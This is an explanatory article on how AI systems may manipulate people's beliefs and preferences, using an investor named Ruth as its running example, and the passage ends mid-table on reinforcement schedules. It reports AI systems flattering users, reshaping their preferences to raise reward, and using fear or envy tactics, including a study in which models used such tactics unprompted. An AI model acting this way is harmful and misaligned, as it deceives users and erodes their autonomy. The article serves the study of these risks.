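# Manipulation of human preferences and behaviour by AI systems, and human autonomy

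## The basic terms of influence, preference and autonomy

AI systems influence people whenever they change what those people believe, want or do. A chatbot can influence a user by correcting a wrong date or by talking a lonely user out of seeing friends. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's judgement. It threatens human autonomy, which means governing one's life by beliefs and values that are in some real sense one's own. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers argued about manipulation well before chatbots existed, often over advertising and patients' consent to treatment. Computer scientists took up the subject later, once software began choosing what people read and then talking with them.

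One example can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose Ruth has $1,000 in savings and asks an AI adviser how to split it between two funds. The safe one tracks the 500 largest companies in the world and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The risky one buys newer companies in robotics, AI and space exploration, and might gain or lose 25% or more. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) invented the funds for a Google DeepMind experiment, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave the choice to about 3,300 people in Britain, the United States and India, with local funds for India.

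### Ways of moving Ruth's money

Suppose Ruth leans toward the safe fund and the adviser pushes her toward the risky one. It can use rational persuasion, pointing out that she will not need the money for twenty years and so can wait out a period of losses, and showing her the fund's past returns and fees. She can check all of this and say no. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. For this reason, the DeepMind experimenters distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong of bypassing a person's judgement, and manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person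 then believes or does, and it may not occur.

The adviser could also change the screen rather than the arguments. If the slider for dividing the money is already set to 80% in the risky fund when Ruth opens the page, she may well leave it there. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named this a nudge, meaning a deliberate change to the setting in which someone chooses, which steers the choice but leaves every option open. Wording can also steer a choice. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

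Whether nudges manipulate is an open question. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in judgement or corrects one. On that test, a plain label with the fund's fees passes and the preset slider probably fails. Defenders of nudging reply that the slider has to start somewhere, but that doesn't make every starting position acceptable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some jostling is unavoidable in a crowded subway car, but this doesn't justify pushing a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

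The adviser deceives Ruth if it plants a false belief, for instance that the risky fund has never had a losing year. She may then reason well and still choose the wrong fund. Both Susser and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation does not require falsehood. Suppose Ruth mentioned in an earlier chat that her brother is richer than she is. The adviser brings him up just before it asks for her decision, and adds that people who play safe at her age often regret it. All of this may be true, but it plays on envy and the fear of missing out, and it works better if she does not notice its purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to test for manipulation, and hiddenness is only one candidate.

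Coercion interferes with Ruth's options but not with her thinking. An adviser that controlled her account could refuse to release any of her money until she moved half of it into the risky fund, and she would know exactly what was happening. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

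Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and also shames the client about their body. Likewise, the adviser may present an accurate table of fees and put the line about the brother directly below it.

### Belief, preference and behaviour

Influence can change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. A belief is something Ruth takes to be true, such as that the risky fund will earn more over five years. A preference is what she wants, or how she ranks the things she could have. She might, for example, rank peace of mind above a chance of riches. Her behaviour is what she does with the money.

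The DeepMind experiment measured some of these separately. Participants said how they would split the $1,000 to earn the most over five years, both before and after the advice. Because the question fixed the goal, a changed answer mostly reflects a changed belief about the funds. The researchers then measured behaviour by offering each person a small extra bonus, a dollar in the United States, to keep or to stake on the split they had just chosen. The closing questionnaire came closer to measuring preferences, with items such as whether a person tends to be willing to take financial risks.

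A person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour can change without the others changing. Ruth may come to believe in the risky fund and still not buy it, because she hates losing money more than she likes making it. She may also buy it without changing her mind, if the slider was already set to it.

A change of preference is the hardest of these changes to judge. Anyone can check a new belief against the facts, such as whether the fund does earn more, and can compare what Ruth did with what she wanted. There is no similar check for a new preference, because the standard itself has changed. Suppose Ruth talks to the adviser every week for a year and slowly acquires a taste for risk, and then the fund loses a quarter of its value. A year earlier she would have been appalled, but now she finds the loss exciting and thanks the adviser.

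Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example about food in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. By then she endorses the influence that changed her, though she might have found it horrifying at the start.

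Someone's later approval of an influence counts for something, but here the influence produced the approval, so the approval cannot show that the influence was acceptable. People also often fail to notice when they receive something other than what they chose, and then endorse the option they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) studied it by asking people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes using a card trick to hand them the other one. If people will defend a choice they never made, Ruth's thanks to the adviser are weak evidence that it treated her well.

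Her original preferences do not settle the matter either. The old Ruth may have been timid for no good reason, and people sometimes make decisions that they know will change their values, such as becoming a parent, the example in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). Asking which option is really better does not always help. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a work of philosophy, supposes that being married and being unmarried are equally worthwhile, so a person's preference has to break the tie. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the earlier preference or the later one. If neither the old Ruth nor the new one has the final word, it makes sense to look at how her preferences changed, and whether she could see what was changing them and could have resisted it.

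### Autonomy

Autonomy ordinarily means self-rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act accordingly. It divides autonomy into authenticity, which means having values and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation or deception, and agency, which is the opportunity and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-control. Ruth can lose any of these without the others. A frozen account takes away her agency. A cultivated taste for risk puts her authenticity in doubt. If she lets the adviser do all her calculations for years, she may no longer be competent to spot a bad answer. Autonomy doesn't require freedom from influence. Her parents and the newspapers shaped her attitude to money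 too, and as Susser and colleagues argue, people can usually reflect on such influences and allow for them when they decide. She can also remain autonomous while taking advice, or while knowingly leaving the split to someone who understands funds better than she does.

### How the systems work

Two different kinds of software could be advising Ruth. The first, a recommender, picks from items that already exist. When she opens an investment app, it estimates how likely she is to click on each article or video, or how long she will watch, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. Suppose it estimates a 12% chance that she will click on a story about a teenager who got rich on robotics shares, and a 3% chance for a guide to cheap index funds. It then places the story above the guide, and uses her clicks to make its next estimates. Engagement usually means the clicks, viewing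 time, replies and return visits that such a service records. Unless somebody adds another measure, the ranking doesn't take into account whether the story was good for her.

A language model writes each answer anew. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and from this it learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. People then rate its answers, and the developers train it further to make the kinds of answers people liked more likely.

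That second stage usually relies on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions that earned more reward become more frequent. The reward can stand for a rater's approval, a click, or a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The procedure does not take into account how the system earned the reward, so if flattering Ruth brings higher ratings than telling her she cannot afford the loss, training will reinforce the flattery.

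The company that runs the adviser can also give the finished model instructions by placing a block of text, called the system prompt, ahead of everything Ruth types. She normally does not see it. The company might use it to set a polite tone or rule out legal advice. In the DeepMind experiment, researchers used it to instruct the model to argue for putting more money into one of the two funds, while the participants understood that they were testing an AI investment platform.

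### Where manipulation comes from

If the adviser manipulates Ruth, someone may have instructed it to. A fund company can put the instruction in the system prompt, and a fraudster can ask a model for messages that will get Ruth to send money. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI-generated content to trick people into handing over money or sensitive information.

A business model can have the same effect without anyone ordering it. A firm that earns commission on the risky fund, or sells advertisers the hours Ruth spends in its app, profits from whatever gets her to invest in the fund or stay in the app. It can arrive at a manipulative product just by testing many versions and keeping the ones that raise revenue. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations or deploy AI sales agents. They also cite several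 studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence, including some AI companions (chatbots designed to provide emotional companionship).

Manipulation can also emerge from training without anyone asking for it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that earns reward over many exchanges has to learn how its users respond, including how they change. An adviser rewarded for a user's satisfaction can serve the tastes she has or give her tastes that are easier to satisfy. The reward does not distinguish between the two, and formal models of preference shift show when changing her tastes earns more reward.

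These sources overlap in practice. The DeepMind team also ran experiments on public policy, in which the model had a hidden instruction to win people over to one side. When the prompt also told it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When the prompt did not ask for such tactics and forbade deception, 8.8% of replies still contained one. In that version, the model had been told to argue for one side but not to manipulate people. The difference matters for anyone trying to stop such influence, because reading the system prompt would expose a company's order but not a habit that the model picked up in training.

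### What a randomised experiment can show

Suppose Ruth talks to the adviser and then moves her money. She might have moved it anyway, after reading the news or thinking it over, and nobody can observe what she would have done without the conversation. Researchers therefore compare groups, assigning people at random either to the treatment or to a control group that goes without it. Random assignment tends to balance the groups on traits such as caution, wealth and suggestibility, as well as traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the cause.

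The savings experiment randomly assigned people to talk to a model instructed to manipulate them, talk to a model with the same hidden goal but no such instruction, or read a set of cards with analysts' comments. Among those who initially favoured the fund that the advice opposed, 65% of the people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate switched most of their money to the other fund. So did 35% of those who read the cards, so the conversation accounts for about 30 percentage points. The gap was smaller when the bonus was at stake, with 62% staking some of it after talking to that model and 52% after reading the cards. The model without the instruction to manipulate was almost as effective, with 62% switching and 60% staking some of their bonus.

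These figures are averages, so they do not show who would have switched anyway. They also depend on the comparison with the cards, which favoured one fund too. The experiment therefore compares a slanted conversation with slanted reading, and comparing either with a balanced adviser might give quite different results. Changing someone's mind is also not necessarily manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because both good arguments and tricks count toward it. One explanation they offer for the large effect in finance is that talking with the model let people explore the technical detail further than the cards did.

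## What makes influence manipulative

Ruth's adviser mentioned her richer brother just before asking for her decision, and what it told her was true. Philosophers disagree about whether such a remark is manipulative, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including charm, nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgement. Every proposed definition has trouble accounting for some of them. The four proposals most relevant to AI place the fault in concealment, in the state of mind the influence produces, in the influencer's lack of interest in good reasons, or in the target's lack of reflection.

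### Hidden influence and the open guilt trip

For Susser and colleagues, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They count an influence as covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Some online advertising fits this definition well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. Suppose an advertiser did use it, to show a girl a diet product when she felt worst about herself. She would see the advertisement but wouldn't know why it had appeared then, so she couldn't take that into account when deciding whether to buy the product.

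Other manipulation happens in plain view. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels the trip.

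Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They argue that once the target notices the influence, she can weigh it in her decision, so the manipulation has not succeeded. That may be right about a clumsy manipulator, but Mike isn't trying to hide anything. Janice can see what he is doing and cancel anyway, because knowing where guilt comes from doesn't always make it go away. Klenk adds a nastier case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and doesn't hide why. After a bad day Wilson relapses, her work suffers and she loses the promotion.

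Some philosophers reply that manipulation requires a hidden aim, even if the influence itself is open. This explains the case of a swindler who poses as a friend, but not Adams, or the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and obviously wants one. Hidden influence also isn't always manipulative. Klenk points out that a patient may simply not notice what a nurse does during an operation.

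Dropping the requirement that manipulation be hidden creates a problem, which Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. If Janice sees what Mike is doing and willingly cancels, it's hard to say what he did wrong. If she cancels unwillingly, his influence starts to look like coercion. But there can be cases between these two, because Mike took away none of her options and she may still have done something that she thought, on balance, she shouldn't do. Hiddenness then seems to make manipulation more effective without being necessary for it. This matters for remedies, since a notice reading "this chatbot is designed to keep you talking" would disclose the influence without necessarily weakening it.

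### Bad states of mind, indifference and reflection

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by settling on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, giving him a false belief about his wife, unjustified jealousy and an obsession with a handkerchief. The remark about Ruth's brother also fits this account, since his wealth has no bearing on which fund suits her and envy is a poor guide to investing.

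Noggle's original version used the manipulator's own standards. On that version, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Other philosophers use an objective standard, on which Mike does manipulate Janice if her guilt is out of proportion. An objective standard suits AI better, because a language model may have no view of its own about what Ruth ought to feel.

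Nagging is a harder case for Noggle's account, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement (akrasia). Wilson's relapse looks like such a mistake, but the parent may not be making one, since a phone can be a reasonable trade for a quiet month.

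On Klenk's account, a manipulator chooses whatever means gets the result and doesn't care whether it shows the target any good reasons. Klenk compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. Klenk used to call the fault carelessness but changed the word to indifference, because "careless" made manipulators sound lazy. Iago, for example, plans carefully and is indifferent only to whether Othello has good reasons for what he comes to believe.

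Klenk's account may be too broad. A health agency might test twenty pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and print the one that gets the most smokers to quit. If it chose the picture only for its effect, it was indifferent in Klenk's sense, yet the picture shows smokers an excellent reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats graphic warnings about smoking as not obviously manipulative, even when they contain no new information. Klenk could accept that the agency manipulates people for their own good, or could reply that it wasn't indifferent because it chose among pictures that all showed a real danger. On the second reply, judging whether an agency was indifferent means looking at which options it was willing to test.

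*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The slider that starts at 80% in the risky fund fits this definition because it works best on people who don't stop to think. Shouting "Stop!" at a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus doesn't engage reflection either, but few people would call that manipulation, so the definition depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) instead says that manipulation does not respect this capacity. This wording excludes the shout, since the pedestrian would presumably approve of it, but respect is no easier to measure than sufficient engagement.

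Sunstein gave an example of open manipulation in an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). Asked for a definition, Sunstein first said that the book had taken fifteen years, that it would be terribly sad if readers disliked it, and that there were two children and two dogs to think of. Sunstein then said that this plea was an act of manipulation, and defined manipulation as a form of trickery. The plea tricked nobody, so it fits the part of the definition about failing to respect people's judgement much better than the part about trickery.

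Every definition of manipulation may have exceptions. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses, being hard to see through and having effects that the target doesn't want. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. Barnhill suggests that in many practical disputes people can skip the definition, find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. This advice is useful for AI, but anyone who wants to count or forbid manipulative replies still has to draw a line.

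### Whether a machine can manipulate

Susser and colleagues' definition includes the word "intentionally", which makes it hard to apply to influence by software. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps the ones that increase purchases or time on the site. It could easily end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. But perhaps nobody chose it, and the algorithm may not intend anything.

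People may be able to manipulate others without intending to manipulate them. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to try to get someone to do something while being reckless about the means. Another philosopher, Kate Manne, describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan never consciously meant them to. If Joan is manipulative, conscious intent isn't necessary. But Joan presumably has some hidden wish to be noticed, and it isn't clear that a ranking algorithm has wishes. Some philosophers therefore say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence only resembles manipulation.

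*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* replaces intentional influence with non-accidental influence, so that recommenders and generative AI aren't automatically excluded. The idea suits trained systems. If a feed shows Ruth alarming stories because such stories got clicks in the past, that isn't an accident, even if nobody planned it. Klenk's account then applies naturally, since a ranking by predicted viewing time isn't based on whether a video gives Ruth a good reason to do anything.

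Another approach starts with the person being influenced. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks what would change for Othello if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Othello would be just as jealous and would have the same complaint about how he became jealous. Klenk concludes that people can be manipulated by technology whether or not it has intentions, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, such as a violation of someone's right to the truth. This account can explain the harm to Othello without reference to Iago's mind, but it needs a theory of what people owe each other. A critic could also object that flirting sometimes manipulates people without wronging them.

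### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Computer scientists need a definition of manipulation they can test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) sorts existing definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. For Ruth's feed, one arrow runs from the choice of story to her mood, another from her mood to her viewing time, and a third from her viewing time to the reward. Because the path from decision to reward passes through her mood, the feed has an incentive to control her mood. It may not actually do so, because the system may never have learned how or training may have stopped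 too early. Drawing the diagram also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether Ruth's mood and her preferences are separate things.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They take no position on whether it has a mind. One test, which the computer scientist Henry Ashton adapted from criminal law, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish without knowing how the system represents the world. It may be easier to change the situation and watch how the system responds. If Ruth stopped responding to envy and the adviser switched to fear, that would look more like planning than chance.

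Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people about this, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes. Even developers don't fully understand what their models do. Researchers may also disagree about how much a user needs to know, since she might know that she is talking to an AI without knowing that its training rewarded approval.

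To measure harm, researchers compare what happened to Ruth with what would have happened otherwise. They can't use her state before she used the feed as the baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with no feed, a feed in order of date, or a competitor's feed, and each choice could give a different answer. Researchers also can't avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, because that would include a program that chooses mathematics exercises, which is supposed to change what students believe.

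Carroll and colleagues built a definition from these axes in a preprint of March 2023. A system manipulates someone if it behaves as if it had an incentive to change that person and were pursuing that incentive intentionally and covertly. Harm isn't required, and the words "as if" mean that nobody has to prove the system has a real incentive or plan. The definition applies even to a lookup table, a fixed list that matches each situation to a response. A table that happened to influence everyone covertly across many settings would count as manipulative, but one that did so to one person in one setting and otherwise responded at random probably wouldn't.

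However, any behaviour can look like the pursuit of some goal. Given a behaviour *x*, we can define an objective *f* that scores *x* as 1 and everything else as 0. A system doing *x* then behaves as if it were maximising *f*, so every covert influence would pass the test. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Keep people watching" sums up thousands of separate choices, whereas "show Ruth this video at 9:14 on Tuesday" is no shorter than the choice it describes. This explains the different verdicts on the lookup tables. The criterion is hard to apply in practice, because there is no general method for finding the shortest description of a behaviour.

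The version that Carroll and colleagues published that October leaves out the "as if" definition and describes the obstacles to including each axis. It still treats covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if not. Janice is a counterexample, because she knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but he did not coerce her; he left her free to go to New York.

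### Definitions without intent

Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, defines AI manipulation without requiring intent. It is subtle and covert influence by an AI system on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The definition covers direct conversation with generative AI but excludes fraudsters' use of AI to deceive others. It has six elements: a change in the user, interaction with the AI as the main cause of that change, a lack of awareness, subtle mechanisms such as personalisation, effects that can build up over time, and the ability to reach many people at once.

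Cheong's reason for not requiring intent is practical. One company may collect the data, another train the model and a third put it into an app, and the combination may steer users in a direction that none of the companies chose. A law or standard that required intent would miss this. But leaving intent out makes the definition very broad. Hardly anyone is fully aware of how a chatbot affects them, and a good tutor personalises explanations too, so a student who slowly comes to understand fractions could meet most of the six elements. If intent doesn't distinguish the tutor from a flatterer, the quality of the influence presumably has to.

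The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues does separate manipulation from rational persuasion, also without mentioning intent. It counts AI outputs as manipulative if they are likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. The tutor's explanation of fractions doesn't exploit biases or misrepresent information, so it counts as rational persuasion, however much it changes the student.

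El-Sayed and colleagues argue that developers should pay more attention to process harm, partly because outcome harm varies so much from one user to another. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer can check a reply for false guarantees or appeals to fear without knowing which of these people will read it. A reply that gives sound arguments can still be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues describe arguments in technical language that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as reasoning.

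The text of a conversation alone doesn't show how much anyone's mind changed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations between people and AI systems and found that the manipulative tactics picked up by automated detectors did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. This does not undermine the idea of process harm, since a tactic can be manipulative even if it fails, but it does mean that researchers need to measure tactics and effects separately.

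### What the manipulated person loses

Manipulation is usually explained as interference with autonomy, but the connection is not simple. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people normally still make their own choices, and that courtship would be poorer without any manipulation. Manipulation can even protect autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. One reply is that Irving interferes with Tonya's autonomy in the short term but protects it in the long term, so an honest way of helping her would still have been better.

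Buss's argument is strongest when manipulation affects a single choice, and weaker when the influence changes what someone wants. Suppose the adviser gave Ruth her taste for risk because clients with that taste trade more often and rate the adviser more highly. Theories of autonomy differ on whether the taste is really hers.

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at how a person's desires fit together, including their desires about which desires should move them. One drug addict takes the drug while wishing the craving didn't move him, and another is glad to be moved by it. Only the second acts on a desire he has made his own. Ruth is glad to be moved by her taste for risk, so on Frankfurt's hierarchical account it belongs to her, however she acquired it. Frankfurt later accepted that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that that person would then be responsible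 for what they did with it.

But an adviser that can produce the taste might also be able to produce the gladness. Gerald Dworkin, another defender of a hierarchical account, originally required that the endorsement itself be free of influences such as manipulation, deception and hypnosis, a condition he called procedural independence. On his version, Ruth's gladness counts only if the adviser didn't manipulate her into it. That seems right, but it can't serve as a definition of manipulation, because defining manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy, and autonomy as endorsement without manipulation, is circular.

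A case in Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) shows why the way people acquire their values seems to matter. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does little else, having formed her values through years of reflection. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things and works less. Their dean wants more output from Beth and hires brainwashers, who study Ann and then, overnight and without Beth's knowledge, replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, completely endorses her new values. Ann and Beth now have the same values, arranged in the same way, so an account of autonomy based only on their present desires implies that they are equally autonomous. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values.

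Ruth's case differs somewhat from Beth's because her taste changed over a year of conversations, and she could have objected to any of them. On Mele's account, it matters whether the adviser engaged her ability to assess her values or bypassed it. Fair arguments for taking more risk would be fine, even over a year, but a year of remarks about her brother, each too small to notice, would be closer to Beth's overnight brainwashing.

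John Christman proposes a test based on how a person came to have a desire. Roughly, the desire is her own if she wouldn't resist it or feel alienated from it on learning that history, as long as her reflection isn't itself the product of something that stops her from thinking clearly. Suppose somebody shows Ruth the logs, including the higher ratings that the adviser earned as she grew bolder. If she is horrified, the taste isn't hers by this test. If she doesn't mind, it may be hers, but a year with the adviser could have shaped her reaction as well as her taste, and it's hard to say what she would think without that influence.

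In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what people can get. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Such preferences form without the person noticing, unlike those of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. Ruth's taste for risk isn't adaptive in this sense if the safe fund is always on her screen. But if the app stopped listing safe funds and she came to find them dull, Elster would doubt that preference even if she endorsed it. One could put the safe funds back and see whether she still finds them dull, although a habit might outlast its cause. Klenk draws on the philosopher David Enoch's argument that such preferences are a problem when an injustice explains them, so it would matter whether the company had a right to hide the safe funds.

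On relational accounts, Ruth's autonomy depends on her dealings with others as well as on her own mind. Paul Benson, for example, used the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband convinces his wife that she is losing her mind. She can still reflect on her desires and endorse them, but she no longer trusts herself to answer for what she does. If the adviser has taught Ruth that she is hopeless with money, her approval of the new taste does little to establish her autonomy. Marina Oshana goes further and holds that autonomy requires actual control over one's own life. On this view, Ruth would lack autonomy if the company could change her tastes again and she couldn't prevent it, even if it never did. Critics object that this denies autonomy to people who freely choose obedience, such as nuns.

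### Everyone's preferences come from somewhere

A sceptic might say that none of this is specific to AI, since Ruth didn't choose her earlier caution either. It came from her parents, who worried about money. Some philosophers generalise the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the manipulation argument, which holds that someone in a world where earlier events determine everything is no freer than a victim of total brainwashing. If that is right, neither Beth nor Ann is free.

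None of the historical accounts, however, requires a preference to be free of outside causes. They distinguish causes by how they affect a person's ability to think about the resulting preference. Parents who teach thrift usually also teach arithmetic, which their grown child can use to work out that she has been too thrifty. Influences also differ in whether they would have continued if they had been bad for the person. Ruth's parents would presumably have stopped praising caution if they had seen it ruining her life, whereas the adviser would have kept encouraging risk as long as the ratings stayed high. This difference affects whom Ruth should trust, so it matters in practice even to someone who accepts the manipulation argument.

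The reply doesn't imply that all human influence is good, since some parents behave like Mike. Small children have few settled values and little ability to assess them, so it is hard to say what an upbringing could bypass. Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it worked, so a father's influence could be manipulative when an AI adviser's is not. The reply also makes autonomy a matter of degree, so Ruth's taste for risk may be partly her own.

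### The accounts applied to three cases

Suppose Ruth uses three products. A feed has learned that she watches longest when she is afraid of falling behind, so it shows her stories about people getting rich suddenly late at night. No employee planned this, and she hasn't noticed it. A chatbot whose training rewarded user approval tells her that putting everything in a risky fund is bold and clever, but she knows it flatters everyone. An assistant gives her accurate, relevant reasons to choose the same fund and answers her questions truthfully, but doesn't tell her that its operator instructed it to favour that fund.

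The accounts of manipulation disagree most about the assistant, because its reasons are good and only its leaning is hidden. Whether it manipulates Ruth often depends on what she assumes. If the assistant lets her think it is impartial, she has a false belief that affects how much she trusts its choice of reasons, even if each reason is sound.

| Account | Feed | Flattering chatbot | Assistant with a hidden leaning |
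|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence: Susser and colleagues | Hidden and exploitative, but nobody intended it | No, because she can see it | Doubtful: hidden, but it may exploit no weakness |
| Faulty mental state: Noggle, by an objective standard | Yes, if her fear is excessive | Yes, if she comes to overrate her plan | Only if she wrongly thinks it impartial |
| Indifference to reasons: Klenk | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether it chose the reasons because they are good or because they sell |
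| Reflective choice: Sunstein | Probably | Probably | Unclear: it engages reflection but withholds a relevant fact |
| "As if" definition: Carroll and colleagues | Yes | No, because she knows | Probably |
| No intent needed: Cheong | Outside its scope | Probably, unless she is fully aware of the effect | Probably |
| Process harm: El-Sayed and colleagues | Outside its scope unless combined with generative AI | Yes, if the praise distorts her decision | No, unless it misrepresents itself or picks its facts selectively |

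## Conditioning behaviour with rewards

The feed that keeps Ruth watching at night influences her through the consequences of what she does, not through argument. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence for more than a century. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a cord or pushing a pole. The cats took a long time to get out at first, but over repeated trials they dropped the movements that didn't work and escaped faster.

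Operant conditioning means changing how often a behaviour occurs by controlling what follows it. B. F. Skinner, who studied it from the 1930s, put rats and pigeons in a small chamber and counted their responses. When a hungry rat happens to press a lever in the chamber, it gets a food pellet. It presses the lever again a little sooner than it otherwise would have, gets another pellet, and before long is pressing steadily. If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the rat's pressing eventually declines, which psychologists call extinction.

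A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. It can add something, such as food, or remove something, such as a loud noise. A punishment makes the behaviour less frequent. These definitions refer only to frequency, so an experimenter can use them without knowing what an animal feels, which Skinner considered a strength. They also leave open whether the animal's preferences have changed. A rat that learns to press a lever for food already wanted food, and may only have found a new way to get it. It is harder to tell whether people's preferences have changed, because their reinforcers include money and approval, and they sometimes come to enjoy for its own sake what they first did for a reward.

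A trainer can also produce behaviour the animal has never shown, by rewarding rough approximations at first and then only progressively closer ones. If pressing the lever brings a reward only while a light is on, the rat learns to press when the light comes on, so the light also gains some control over the pressing.

People respond to conditioning in simple tasks. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* reports that college students "act very much indeed like experimental animals" when they receive the same treatment. Choosing a career or a government is very different from making a simple movement, and the dispute over conditioning has mostly been about how far such results extend.

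### Schedules of reinforcement

A trainer doesn't have to reward every response. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward, and the four basic schedules produce quite different behaviour.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Usual pattern | Rough everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | A pause after each reward, then a fast run | A café's stamp card |
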